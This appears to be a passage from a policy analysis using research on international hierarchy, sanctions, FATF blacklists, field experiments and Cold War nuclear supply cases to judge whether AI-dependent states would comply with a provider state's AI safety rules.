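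| Effect of moving from 0 to 1 on the index | Coefficient | Best estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security hierarchy on defence spending | −1.46 | 77% lower | 38% to 91% lower |
| Economic hierarchy on defence spending | +0.12 | 13% higher | 29% lower to 81% higher |
| Security hierarchy on the odds of starting a dispute | −0.96 | 62% lower | 15% to 83% lower |
| Economic hierarchy on the odds of starting a dispute | −0.21 | 19% lower | 45% lower to 21% higher |

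The first estimate is large partly because it is for a full point on the index, which is a big change. *Shared Norms, Hierarchical Maintenance, and International Hierarchy* (Kurz 2013), a University of North Texas doctoral dissertation that builds on Lake's data, reports that the average country scored about 0.2 for security. Moving from 0 to 0.2 is associated with a quarter less defence spending. A country that would otherwise spend 4 per cent of GDP would spend 3 per cent, which is still a large difference. For comparison, being involved in a militarised dispute is associated with about twice the spending.

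The economic estimate is close to zero, but its range is wide enough that a fairly large effect in either direction remains possible. The ranges for the two kinds of hierarchy do not overlap for defence spending, so their links to it differ. For starting disputes, the ranges overlap a good deal, so the difference may be due to chance.

*Rules and Enforcement* reports two explanations that Lake gave for the missing economic effect. His economic indicators may be poor, or economic subordination may bring no promise of American protection. The second seems more likely, since a country that pegs its currency to the dollar has no particular reason to expect American help in a war and still has to pay for its own army.

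AI dependence looks much more like economic dependence than security dependence. A ministry that rents an American model is a customer, and the rental doesn't come with a promise to defend its country. Lake's best-known result is therefore weak evidence that AI customers will accept American authority.

Kurz's figures support the same conclusion. Since 1983 the State Department has published a list of UN General Assembly votes that it considers important and lobbies on. Agreement with the United States on these votes has a correlation of 0.30 with security hierarchy and −0.12 with economic hierarchy. Both correlations are weak and don't account for other differences between countries, but the second gives no sign that economic dependence makes governments more cooperative.

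### Trust, free-riding or a quiet neighbourhood

Even for security, low defence spending is hard to interpret. Lake would see a subordinate state that has given up autonomy in exchange for protection, while Olson and Zeckhauser would see a small ally free-riding on a large ally's spending.

DiGiuseppe and Poast, in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, offer some support for the first reading. Using data on military spending and defence pacts from 1950 to 2001, they find that states allied with democracies tend to spend less on their militaries. They argue that democracies make more credible allies, so their partners can disarm with confidence. This finding is consistent with trust, but also with free-riding, because even a selfish government would have to arm itself if it doubted the American promise to defend it.

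We can learn more from what the protector asked for than from what the ally spent. Low spending was part of the bargain if Washington accepted a small army in return for bases, but it was free-riding, at least in American eyes, if Washington kept asking for more and did not get it. Germany has done some of both. It has hosted American forces for decades, but in 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw about a quarter of those forces, calling Germany "delinquent" in its defence spending.

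A third possibility is that many subordinates faced little threat. American hierarchy is strongest around the Caribbean, where few countries have had to fear invasion by a neighbour. The re-analysis adjusts for disputes, other alliances, income, democracy and military capabilities, but not for region. Lake would probably answer that the region is peaceful because the United States dominates it. He may be right, but budget data alone cannot show whether he is.

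Lake also reports that subordinates are more likely to join a war once their dominant state is in it. This is closer to compliance, because the subordinate often has no immediate interest in the conflict. However, he considers much of this support purely symbolic. Nearly all Latin American states followed the United States into the two world wars, but they contributed few or no resources. Declaring war still carried some risk, but doing so without contributing much is similar to passing a law on data centres without hiring inspectors.

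Budgets for AI safety would be equally ambiguous evidence of trust. Suppose Kenya has no institute for testing models and relies on published American results. It may trust the American testers, want to save money, or think the models aren't dangerous enough to bother testing. Withdrawing a model from its ministries on the testers' advice, despite some disadvantage to itself, would be a better sign of trust.

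### Do rewards and punishments work?

If a dominant state has authority, its subordinates should comply after it punishes or rewards them. Kurz tested this on 14,384 observations, each pairing the United States with another country in a given year, although missing data reduced the main analyses to between about 2,000 and 3,500 observations. He counted a country as subordinate if it scored above 0.2 on either of Lake's indexes, which gave 3,558 observations.

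Kurz used five measures of compliance: voting with the United States on important UN votes, similar alliances, free-market policies, respect for human rights, and democracy. He counted a punishment or reward fully in the year it happened and the year after, then reduced its weight to zero over ten years. The exception was foreign aid, which he entered in dollars.

| American action | More compliance on | Less compliance on |
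|---|---|---|
| Military intervention against the government | Democracy | None |
| CIA installation of a new government | None | None |
| Sanctions | None | UN votes, human rights |
| Military intervention in support of the government | None | None |
| CIA support for the government | None | Human rights, democracy |
| Foreign aid | UN votes | Alliances, human rights |

Only two of the thirty combinations show more compliance, and six show less. The effect of intervention on democracy is large, nearly 5 points on a scale from −10 to 10, but there were only 18 such interventions between 1946 and 2005. The effect of aid on UN votes is statistically significant but very small. The average recipient got $224 million a year, which by Kurz's estimate is associated with a rise of about one percentage point in agreement with the United States. Sanctions seem to reduce that agreement, but this effect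 is also doubtful because the estimate is only 1.6 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of about two.

These five measures of obedience are imperfect. American governments have often favoured democracy and human rights, but they have also supported dictators who fought communists, so a dictator who received CIA help may have been doing exactly what Washington wanted. Kurz acknowledges this and suggests that rewards may secure narrow favours that his measures miss. UN votes are the best of the five, because the State Department stated how it wanted countries to vote and then asked them to do so. An AI rule about recording chip rentals would be even more specific, and a reward tied to it might work better than general aid.

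Subordinate states differed somewhat from others even without recent rewards or punishments. They agreed with the United States on UN votes 4 percentage points more often, and their democracy scores were almost 1 point higher, but their human rights scores were about a third of a point lower on a scale from 0 to 8. Their alliances were also more similar to those of the United States, but Kurz had used alliances to decide which states were subordinate. He sees these results as a sign that some states follow American expectations without being forced. He also concedes that states which already agreed with Washington may have been more likely to enter its hierarchy, and another chapter of the dissertation finds that hierarchy is associated with shared norms, such as a common type of government. On this evidence, legitimacy has at most a small effect.

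Subordinates that had been the target of a US intervention complied more on two measures when more Americans had died in it, perhaps because the losses showed that Washington was serious. Kurz had expected heavy losses to encourage defiance by making the United States look weak. Where interventions had failed, other subordinates in the region complied less, with alliances less similar to those of the United States and worse human rights. This result is fragile because there were very few failures. If it carries over to AI, a provider that cut off a customer and then had to restore supply without achieving anything would lose some of its hold over its other customers.

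### Threats that work before anyone carries them out

These results may understate how well sanctions work, because governments mostly punish states that have already disobeyed, and those states are the least afraid of punishment. Suppose 100 countries would like to break a rule. The threat of sanctions deters 90 of them, which depend heavily on the United States. The other 10 break the rule, and sanctions make only one of them comply. A study of the sanctions that the United States imposed would report a success rate of 10 per cent, although the policy had prevented or ended 91 of 100 violations.

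In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that threatened countries with the loss of American aid if they acquired the most sensitive nuclear technology. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that from then on, states that depended more on the United States, economically and for their security, were less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme. Sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way, because the governments behind them were isolated and had little to lose.

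This is the best statistical support for the idea that dependence produces compliance. Miller's measure of dependence includes trade and aid as well as alliances. But the evidence has limits as a guide to AI. Few states have started a nuclear weapons programme, so the estimates rest on a small number of decisions. The most dependent states often had an American promise to defend them, and therefore less need for a bomb. Miller thinks dependent states may also be more sensitive to norms the United States promotes, in which case fear is only part of the explanation.

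The nuclear rule was also unusually clear, and foreign intelligence has a fair chance of noticing something as large as a weapons programme, but a government that stops checking who rents its chips does nothing visible. In the earlier formula, Miller's cases had a high L, because losing American support would have hurt, and a fairly high q, the chance of being caught and punished. Many AI customers would have a high L but a lower q.

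### The selection problem

International lawyers have long observed that states keep most of their agreements most of the time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, doubted that this meant much. States may comply because their treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. The paper calls an agreement deep if it requires a large departure from what states would do without it. In a deep agreement, each state usually gains more by cheating while the others comply, so the agreement needs stronger enforcement. A high rate of compliance with shallow treaties does not show that deep ones can do without stronger enforcement.

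A rule can have a high compliance rate and still change little behaviour. In a hypothetical example, one AI rule requires 100 governments to publish a national AI strategy. Eighty would have done so anyway, and 85 do so under the rule. A second rule requires the same governments to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres. Five would have done so anyway, and 45 do so under the rule. A regime that wanted a high compliance rate would choose the first rule, at 85 per cent against 45, even though it changes the behaviour of only 5 governments, compared with 40 under the second.

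The other problem is that governments choose whether to join. If only governments that already oppose anonymous chip rentals sign a treaty against them, members will allow fewer such rentals than non-members even if the treaty has no effect. Researchers cannot assign treaties at random, so they try to compare members with non-members that were about equally likely to join.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu 2016) finds that states that had ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the kind of state that tends to join. The treaty therefore seems to do more than attract states that would have complied anyway, though the adjustment covers only differences that the researchers could estimate. A leader who signs after privately giving up on a bomb would still make the treaty look more effective than it is.

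Fuhrmann and Lupu's result does not show why members refrained from seeking nuclear weapons. Ratifying may have created a sense of obligation, brought inspectors who would have noticed a weapons programme, or made a later breach more embarrassing. The reason matters for an AI regime because inspections of data centres will be much weaker than nuclear inspections for some time, so the regime might have to rely more on a sense of obligation.

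### Blacklists and money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force is similar enough to a chip club to be a useful comparison. The G7 governments set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism. Its roughly forty members write recommendations that are not legally binding. Around 200 countries and territories have still committed to following them, most through regional bodies, and most had no vote when the members wrote them.

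The task force has these countries assessed and publishes two lists. The grey list names governments that have promised to correct serious faults by a deadline. The blacklist, on which Iran and North Korea have spent many years, names those the task force considers most dangerous. The task force asks other governments to make their banks apply extra checks or stronger measures to blacklisted countries. It does not fine anyone, but banks take longer and charge more to deal with a listed country, or stop dealing with it, and the country's importers and borrowers bear the cost.

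Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, studied how quickly countries criminalized terrorist financing as the Financial Action Task Force recommends. Countries on the task force's list of noncompliant states did so sooner than unlisted ones. Morse attributes this to pressure from banks and investors, which treat the list as information about risk, and argues that this pressure works when countries are competing for foreign capital.

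Listed countries are not a random group, which complicates the estimate. They get on the list because their laws are weak, so they have more left to change, and they receive a plan that sets out what to change first. But there is less reason than with a treaty to worry that these governments were already willing to comply, because they did not volunteer for the list and had often ignored the same recommendation for years.

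In this case, economic dependence led to legal change in states that had little say in the rules, which one would not expect from Lake's economic index. The difference may be that the task force makes a specific demand and lifts the penalty once the government meets it, whereas the sanctions and aid in Kurz's study served many purposes at once. A provider state that wants a law on chip rentals would probably do better to publish the standard, list the countries that fall short and remove them promptly when they comply than to rely on its customers' general sense of obligation.

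The evidence on what happens after the law passes is much less encouraging. The task force grades countries separately on their laws and on their results. Its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 per cent of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. On one of the hardest subjects, identifying who really owns a company, 52 per cent had the necessary laws but only 9 per cent got effective results. A field experiment in which researchers posed as customers seeking anonymous shell companies found a similar gap between rules and practice.

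Some of these governments are surely evading the rule, and others lack the investigators to apply it. Either way, the list rewards legislation, because that is what an assessor can see most easily. Checking who rents AI chips is much like checking who owns a company, since the real customer or owner can hide behind a respectable name. If a provider removed countries from its list as soon as they passed a record-keeping law, most would pass one, but the provider might learn little about who was using the chips.

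## Experiments on sanctions, consent and rule-following

A blacklisted government may pass the required law because it believes in the rule, fears how banks will react or wants to look respectable. Researchers can seldom separate these motives using statistics on real states. Experimenters can, because they assign rules to people at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. But their participants are farmers, company agents and students rather than governments.

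### Elected and unelected monitors

The most direct test of legitimacy took place in Uganda, where Baldassarri and Grossman had 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives play a public goods game. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) explains the usual rules. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters double and share equally among everyone. Suppose ten farmers have 10 tokens each. If all put in everything, each ends up with 20. If one puts in nothing and the other nine put in everything, that farmer ends up with 28 and the others with 18. Each farmer does best by holding back, but if they all do so, each is left with 10.

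Baldassarri and Grossman gave one member of a group of farmers the power to punish the others. Some groups elected this monitor, and others had one picked by lottery. Farmers contributed more under elected monitors, although both kinds had the same powers. In a companion paper on the same cooperatives, *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri (2012) report that a monitor from inside the group raised contributions in general, and that the size of the effect depended on how the monitor was chosen.

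Both kinds of monitor could impose the same penalty, so the extra contributions look like an effect of legitimacy, which the compliance formula from the discussion of defection leaves out. But if farmers elected people they expected to punish cheats more reliably, they would have had more reason to fear punishment as well as to think it legitimate.

Other experiments make consent look less dependable. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, put cooperative and non-cooperative players in separate groups. Both kinds of group generally obeyed when the experimenters imposed rules with high punishments, but the non-cooperative groups failed to cooperate when they could vote on the rules. This is compatible with the Ugandan result, because the farmers chose who would punish them but did not vote on whether anyone would. An AI regime might likewise benefit from letting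 dependent states elect the panel that approves cut-offs, but it might suffer if those states could also vote to end inspections.

*Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) let players transfer their power to punish to others without an election. Cooperative players who did not want to punish gave their power to those who did, and these groups sustained cooperation where groups without transfers could not. This resembles Lake's contract, in which states accept an enforcer because they value the order it keeps. But an enforcer also needs good information. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* reports a 30-round game in which players had imperfect information about one another. Giving one player all the power to punish ended perverse punishment but did not increase cooperation. A provider state that cannot see who rents chips abroad would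 also have to enforce rules with imperfect information.

How an enforcer gets its power can probably matter to governments, as it did to the Ugandan farmers, even when the penalty is the same, but the size of the effect may be very different. The farmers already belonged to the same cooperatives and would go on meeting after the game, whereas Kenya and Poland may have little to do with each other. The farmers also played for small sums and decided only for themselves, while a minister who accepts foreign inspectors opens a whole country's data centres to them and has to defend the decision to voters. The United States has power over chips because of where the chip industry grew up, not because it was elected or chosen by lot, so if its customers voted later, they might see the vote as a formality.

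### Asking firms to break the rules

The Financial Action Task Force's standards require firms that set up companies for customers to find out who those customers are. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms do. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up a confidential company. In 48 per cent of their replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they did not ask for any identity document.

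In the same project, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017, *Anonymous shell companies*) compared firms in three kinds of country. They sent 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms in 2011 and 2012, and counted a firm as fully compliant if it demanded photo identification certified by a notary or similar official. The percentages below are rounded shares of all requests.

| Firm's response | Tax havens | OECD countries | Developing countries |
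|---|---|---|---|
| Demanded certified photo identification | 37 | 13 | 10 |
| Demanded photo identification, but not certified | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Demanded no photo identification | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Refused the business | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Did not reply | 33 | 47 | 56 |

The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries, many of which belong to the task force and promoted its rules. The tax havens are mainly small offshore centres that came under pressure to adopt them. Firms in tax havens complied fully nearly three times as often as firms in OECD countries, partly because more of them replied. Among firms that offered to set up a company, 61 per cent in tax havens demanded certified identification, against 33 per cent in OECD countries and 28 per cent in developing ones. But requests to firms in tax havens led to offers that broke the rules almost as often (24 per cent) as requests to firms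 in OECD countries (27 per cent).

Allred and colleagues suggest that tax havens complied more because they had little international power and earned a good deal from setting up companies, so being blacklisted would have hurt them badly. Nobody could put similar pressure on the United States. Licensing the firms that set up companies also helped. Findley and colleagues note that several countries that regulated these firms had near-perfect records, while the United States did not license them. Pressure on weak states can therefore produce more than compliance on paper if their governments then supervise the firms.

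No one could have inferred these findings from the official grades. The task force graded countries on three relevant recommendations, and the grades on two of them did not predict whether a country's firms obeyed. Grades on the third, which requires governments to be able to find a company's real owner, explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in whether firms obeyed.

Allred and colleagues also varied the emails at random. Some mentioned only the customer's wish for confidentiality. Others cited the international rules, and some of these added a warning about penalties or an appeal to do the right thing. None of these additions raised full compliance across the whole sample. In tax havens, the appeal to do the right thing raised outright refusals from 6 to 14 per cent. The warning about penalties lowered full compliance from 40 to 24 per cent, apparently because firms that would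 otherwise have asked for documents did not reply. These results are weak evidence about real enforcement, because the warning came from a stranger who wanted to get round the rules, not from an inspector.

Offers to pay extra for secrecy had a clearer effect, and firms that received them demanded certified documents much less often. AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that mentioning the US tax authority reduced offers of anonymous companies, but also reduced the number of firms that asked for the right documents. Fear of a powerful foreign agency seems to have made some firms avoid the customer rather than follow the procedure. Data centres might also respond to American penalties by turning away all customers from certain countries, including honest ones.

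The rich states' poor record could harm an AI regime in two ways. It could make the regime less legitimate, because a country told to identify everyone who rents its chips could point out that American firms don't identify their own customers. The experiment provides no evidence that this lowers compliance, and the tax havens complied more than the rule-makers did. The more certain harm is that customers who want to avoid checks can go to the rule-maker's own firms. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a lax American cloud company could do more harm than a lax one in a small dependent state.

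Of the three designs, this one is the closest to AI rules. The firms did not know that anyone was studying them, and the task, checking a distant customer's identity, is nearly the same. But the stakes were much lower, because a shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, while renting a large block of AI chips costs far more. A data centre therefore has more reason both to look into the customer and to want the money. Regulators would also have fewer large cloud companies to supervise than small incorporation firms. The incorporation firms had only a few emails to judge a customer by, whereas a cloud company can watch a customer's use of its machines for months. The results from the tax havens may be a good guide to small countries that earn much of their income from hosting foreign customers' computers, but a poor one to countries where data centres are a minor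 business.

### Making trade depend on contributions

Nordhaus's climate club assumes that countries left outside will not retaliate. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) studied what happens when those countries can retaliate. They had 600 students at two German universities play a game in groups of five for 25 rounds. The game represented countries that trade with one another and can each contribute to a public good, though the students saw only cards and tokens.

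Each group played five rounds with trade and contributions separate, then voted on whether to link them, and voted again every five rounds. In a linked game, contributors restrict trade with non-contributors, who retaliate. In the version with high gains from trade, a player earns 3 tokens more by not contributing when the issues are separate. When they are linked, each player gets 22 tokens if all contribute and 17 if nobody does, while a lone contributor gets 2. Contributing then earns a player more only if at least three of the other four also contribute, or all four if gains from trade are low.

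Barrett and Dannenberg compared two rules for deciding whether to link the issues. Under the unilateral rule, one vote could link them for the whole group. Under the multilateral rule, linking needed three votes out of five when gains from trade were high and four when they were low, and everyone who had voted for it then had to contribute for the next five rounds.

| Decision rule | Gains from trade | Groups that linked, first and last vote | Contributions in linked groups, first and last vote |
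|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | High | 80%, then 80% | 85%, then 94% |
| Multilateral | High | 50%, then 95% | 98%, then 99% |
| Unilateral | Low | 100%, then 75% | 58%, then 72% |
| Multilateral | Low | 40%, then 75% | 100%, then 100% |

Before the first vote, players contributed 40 to 46 per cent of the time, so linking usually helped. It was risky when one player could impose it and the gains from trade were low. After the first vote, groups in that condition earned an average of 10.8 tokens a round, slightly less than the 11.3 they had earned with the issues separate. In 15 of the 18 cases in which groups under the unilateral rule failed to coordinate, they kept failing or gave up on linking.

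The advantage of the multilateral rule depended on players having to keep their promises. In a further treatment, a majority still decided but nobody had to keep a promise, and groups did no better than under the unilateral rule. Players needed to know that the others would contribute. Similarly, a vote by 150 governments for AI safety rules may achieve little unless it binds them.

The two versions of the game roughly match two kinds of American leverage. Losing access to chips would be like the version with high gains from trade, while losing hosted models, which are easier to replace, would be more like the version with low gains, where one-sided linking did worst. If Washington alone made access to models depend on safety rules, cooperation could start quickly and then break down.

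But all five players had the same amount to lose and could retaliate in kind, whereas Kenya cannot cut off American chips. In Barrett and Dannenberg's theory, linking works more easily when outsiders cannot retaliate, so a provider state might succeed where a student failed. Coordination could be harder among 190 governments than among five students, although governments can negotiate and the students were not allowed to talk. The students could also recover from a mistake in the next round, and they took home about €11 to €21 on average. A government that loses its chip supply for a year may never regain its position, and its successor may not honour the bargain.

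Two forms of disobedience that matter for AI were also impossible in this game, so it probably understates them. One is paper compliance, in which a cabinet adopts a rule but agencies and firms don't carry it out. In the game, handing in the contributing card was itself the contribution. The other is leaving the group for a rival one with easier rules, as a state might by moving to Chinese suppliers.

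### What the public wants from AI rules

Survey experiments can measure views on AI directly, though respondents face no consequences for their answers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each respondent chose one proposal from each of nine pairs. The proposals differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

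Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, and making it international raised it by about 3. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. The publics of the two main provider states, China and the United States, were the least eager for international rules that would bind their own countries.

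*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found more support among Americans. Respondents thought American dominance in AI was very important, but still preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern AI. Americans may like the general idea of an international body more than an international rule presented as one of several specific proposals.

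Neither result shows whether people would accept rules from another state. A German who chooses "international" rules may be thinking of the European Union or the United Nations rather than conditions on an American export licence. Who makes the rules probably matters, since Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, finds that geopolitical rivalry affects whom people trust to govern AI. People who think AI benefits society and who support international cooperation trust a wider range of actors, including rivals. A limited search found no survey experiment that kept an AI rule the same and varied only its author (the United States, China or a body that includes the respondent's own country). Such an experiment would most directly test whether the public in a dependent state objects to a rule or to its author.

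Officials, who would make the decisions, may also differ from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, but its preference for international rules was not significantly different. If officials resemble the first group, governments may be less willing than their voters to give up innovation for safety, but no more opposed to international rules.

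## Nuclear supply and the non-proliferation regime

Since the 1950s a few countries have sold nuclear reactors and fuel to many others on condition that the buyers use them peacefully. This regime comes closer than any other past regime to trading access to a dangerous technology for safeguards. The civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to separate. A reactor that makes electricity also produces plutonium, which a country can extract from the used fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing and use to build a bomb. Enrichment, which concentrates the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, can produce fuel for power stations or material for weapons.

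### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All the others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use. The five promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, but they do not have to open their own weapons plants to inspectors.

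The other members get two promises in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but sets no deadline. Inspectors can therefore check the weaker states' compliance from the first year, but nobody can say exactly when the five have broken their promise to disarm. The promise of technology is also vague. Cleary (2012) reports in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* that the United States has traditionally neither denied nor acknowledged that Article IV includes a right to make nuclear fuel.

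The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to sell reprocessing and enrichment plants if the buyer accepts inspection. In the 1970s each supplier decided for itself what was too dangerous to sell, and suppliers often disagreed. How customers responded to pressure depended a good deal on what else they could buy.

| Customer | What it stood to lose | What substitute it had | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
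| India, from 1974 | Canadian help and American fuel | Its own uranium and engineers; later French fuel | Kept its weapons option and tested again in 1998 |
| Brazil, 1975–77 | American fuel and goodwill | West German reactors and fuel plants | Kept the West German deal |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | American loans, a Canadian reactor and perhaps military protection | French reactors | Cancelled a reprocessing plant |
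| Taiwan, 1973–88 | American protection, reactors and fuel | Small purchases from European firms | Stopped, resumed in secret and stopped again |
| Euratom, 1978–95 | American fuel | European and Soviet enrichment | Put off new terms for 17 years |
| Pakistan, 1976–98 | American aid and a French reprocessing plant | Parts bought secretly in Europe, and Chinese help | Built the bomb |

### India, Brazil and the suppliers' group

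India made the plutonium for its first nuclear device in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, using American heavy water. India had promised to use both peacefully, but the reactor was under almost no inspection. India exploded the device in May 1974 and described the test as peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but Indian engineers learned to build reactors of the Canadian type themselves. The United States later stopped sending fuel for a power station near Mumbai, but France took over the supply. India's choice did hurt it, since uranium shortages later forced its reactors to run well below capacity, but not enough to make it accept inspection of all its plants.

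After India's 1974 nuclear test, seven exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their customers had no seat when they wrote the first guidelines. The group now has 48 members, which decide by consensus what they will sell and on what conditions. It has no power to punish anyone, and each member applies the guidelines through its own export law. The group took until 1992, 18 years after the test, to make inspection of all a customer's nuclear activities a general condition of sale.

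West Germany's deal with Brazil showed why the suppliers needed an agreement. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants, although Brazil had not joined the NPT. The United States would not have sold Brazil those plants. It had also stopped taking new long-term orders for enriched uranium in 1974 and made many existing orders conditional, so Brazil had good reason to look for another supplier. In 1977 President Carter pressed both governments to give up the enrichment and reprocessing plants, but West Germany issued the export licences anyway.

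The American pressure had some effect. Brazil accepted inspection of the West German plants and of any others it built over the next twenty years using the same process. West Germany announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants after this one. But the Brazilian navy then developed enrichment by centrifuge, a different process from the one West Germany had sold, and so kept its work outside the inspections. An AI rule that covered only one type of chip would leave a similar gap.

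The episode also hurt American exporters. In *Korean Reprocessing* (1975), a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Habib and Lord observed that strict US conditions had helped shut American reactor makers out of the Brazilian market. Some officials thought the policy self-defeating because the United States had lost both the sales and its influence over Brazil's programme. An AI provider that is alone in imposing safety conditions runs the same risk.

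### South Korea

The suppliers worked together much better over South Korea. Its president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops there. Burr (2017) reports in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* that South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, partly because Canada made this a condition of selling it a reactor. South Korea kept negotiating with France for a small reprocessing plant, which an American official calculated could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs.

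According to *The Failed Plan* (Han, 2023), American officials regarded South Korea's treaty obligations as "paper assurances" because the government could renounce them once it had the plant. They therefore opposed the plant even under inspection. South Korea refused to cancel it in September and again in October 1975, and offered to let Americans inspect it instead. Habib and Lord thought Park's government believed that the United States was bluffing and that other countries would happily sell it reactors. They proposed threatening to withdraw $249 million in reactor loans. They ruled out threats to existing fuel contracts or to military protection, and warned that the United States had less leverage wherever South Korea had another supplier.

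The United States therefore lobbied the other suppliers. Canada postponed its reactor sale. France kept its offer open but promised not to oppose a South Korean cancellation. A French official had said that reprocessing plants made little money, and asked only that the French firm recover its costs. American experts then offered help with reactor design, safety and fuel manufacture, on condition that South Korea gave up the reprocessing plant. South Korea cancelled the contract on 29 January 1976, three days after Canada signed its reactor agreement. Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had struck a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

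In the earlier compliance formula, this diplomacy raised L, the loss from having to use the best substitute, because South Korea could no longer defy Washington and still count on buying from Canada. A provider of AI models would have more trouble doing this. It might persuade a rival to hold back its next model, but nobody can withdraw the open-weight models that customers have already downloaded.

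Historians disagree about why Park gave way. Several credit American promises of continued military support. Han argues that the offer of technical help decided the matter, since the American documents record no exchange of military protection for the plant. That is a fair point about what the two sides offered. But in August 1975 the American defence secretary had told Park that a Korean weapons effort was the one thing that could undermine their political relationship, and Park, who relied on more than 40,000 American troops, hardly needed a more explicit warning. The disagreement matters for AI because most customers of American models have no American troops to lose. If Han is right, technology alone can secure compliance, but if the other historians are right, South Korea is a poor guide to what Kenya or Brazil would do.

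### Taiwan

Taiwan depended even more heavily on American protection and gave in more often. But it also kept going back on its promises, as Burr (2007) recounts in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. In 1973 its foreign minister told American visitors that it had dropped the idea of a reprocessing plant. In September 1976 it promised to stop all work related to reprocessing, but by January 1977 its nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about the technology. An inspector then found an unmonitored exit from the research reactor's used-fuel pond.

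The United States responded with demands that few governments would accept. Taiwan had to suspend the reactor, send its plutonium to America and avoid any work that Washington judged useful for a bomb. It agreed, and the American ambassador called its effort to comply "honest, albeit reluctant". But in 1978 American experts suspected secret enrichment work at a military institute. President Chiang Ching-kuo complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but then made a broader promise. Ten years later a senior scientist left for the United States with the CIA's help, and American officials found a laboratory that violated the earlier agreements. Taiwan dismantled it and shut the reactor down.

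This is close to what Hurd expects under coercion, where a state complies only where inspectors can see. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, says the IAEA played a vital part in finding the secret activities, because Taiwan volunteered little. AI inspectors would have a harder task, since a data centre can switch workloads within minutes without leaving evidence comparable to plutonium-bearing fuel.

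Taiwan was also divided, much as in Lake's model of indirect rule. Its power company and civilian officials wanted American reactors, while some scientists and soldiers wanted a bomb. The American ambassador urged Washington to strengthen the "moderates" by considering their requests for reactor licences favourably. A provider state might similarly give chips sooner to a ministry that is willing to enforce safety rules.

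The United States protected both South Korea and Taiwan, but it had helped give them reasons to want nuclear weapons. Park wanted a bomb because American troops were leaving, and Taiwan had reason to want one because Washington was preparing to recognise Beijing and end their defence treaty. In January 1979, just after the United States had recognised Beijing and announced the end of the treaty, a senior Taiwanese official argued at a conference that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Both governments depended on the United States enough to give way, but they kept looking for a way out of their commitments because they doubted its protection.

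### Customers that could refuse

In 1978 the United States passed a law that tightened the conditions on all its nuclear exports. *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977-1981* describes the law and Carter's ban on reprocessing as together marking a clear change of policy. The law required the government to renegotiate its existing agreements to require American consent before customers reprocessed American fuel. Taiwan was negotiating a new agreement by the end of the year, and the draft included a confidential assurance that Taiwan still considered itself bound by its secret promises.

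Euratom, which managed nuclear supplies for the European Community, saw no reason to reopen its agreement with the United States, which ran until 1995. Britain and France already had large reprocessing industries. The United States held up new exports for a few months in 1978, until Euratom agreed to talks, and American presidents then waived the requirement every year from 1980. Europe meanwhile opened its own enrichment plants and also bought Soviet enrichment services. The new agreement of 1995 gave the United States its right of consent, but granted that consent in advance for Europe's existing reprocessing plants.

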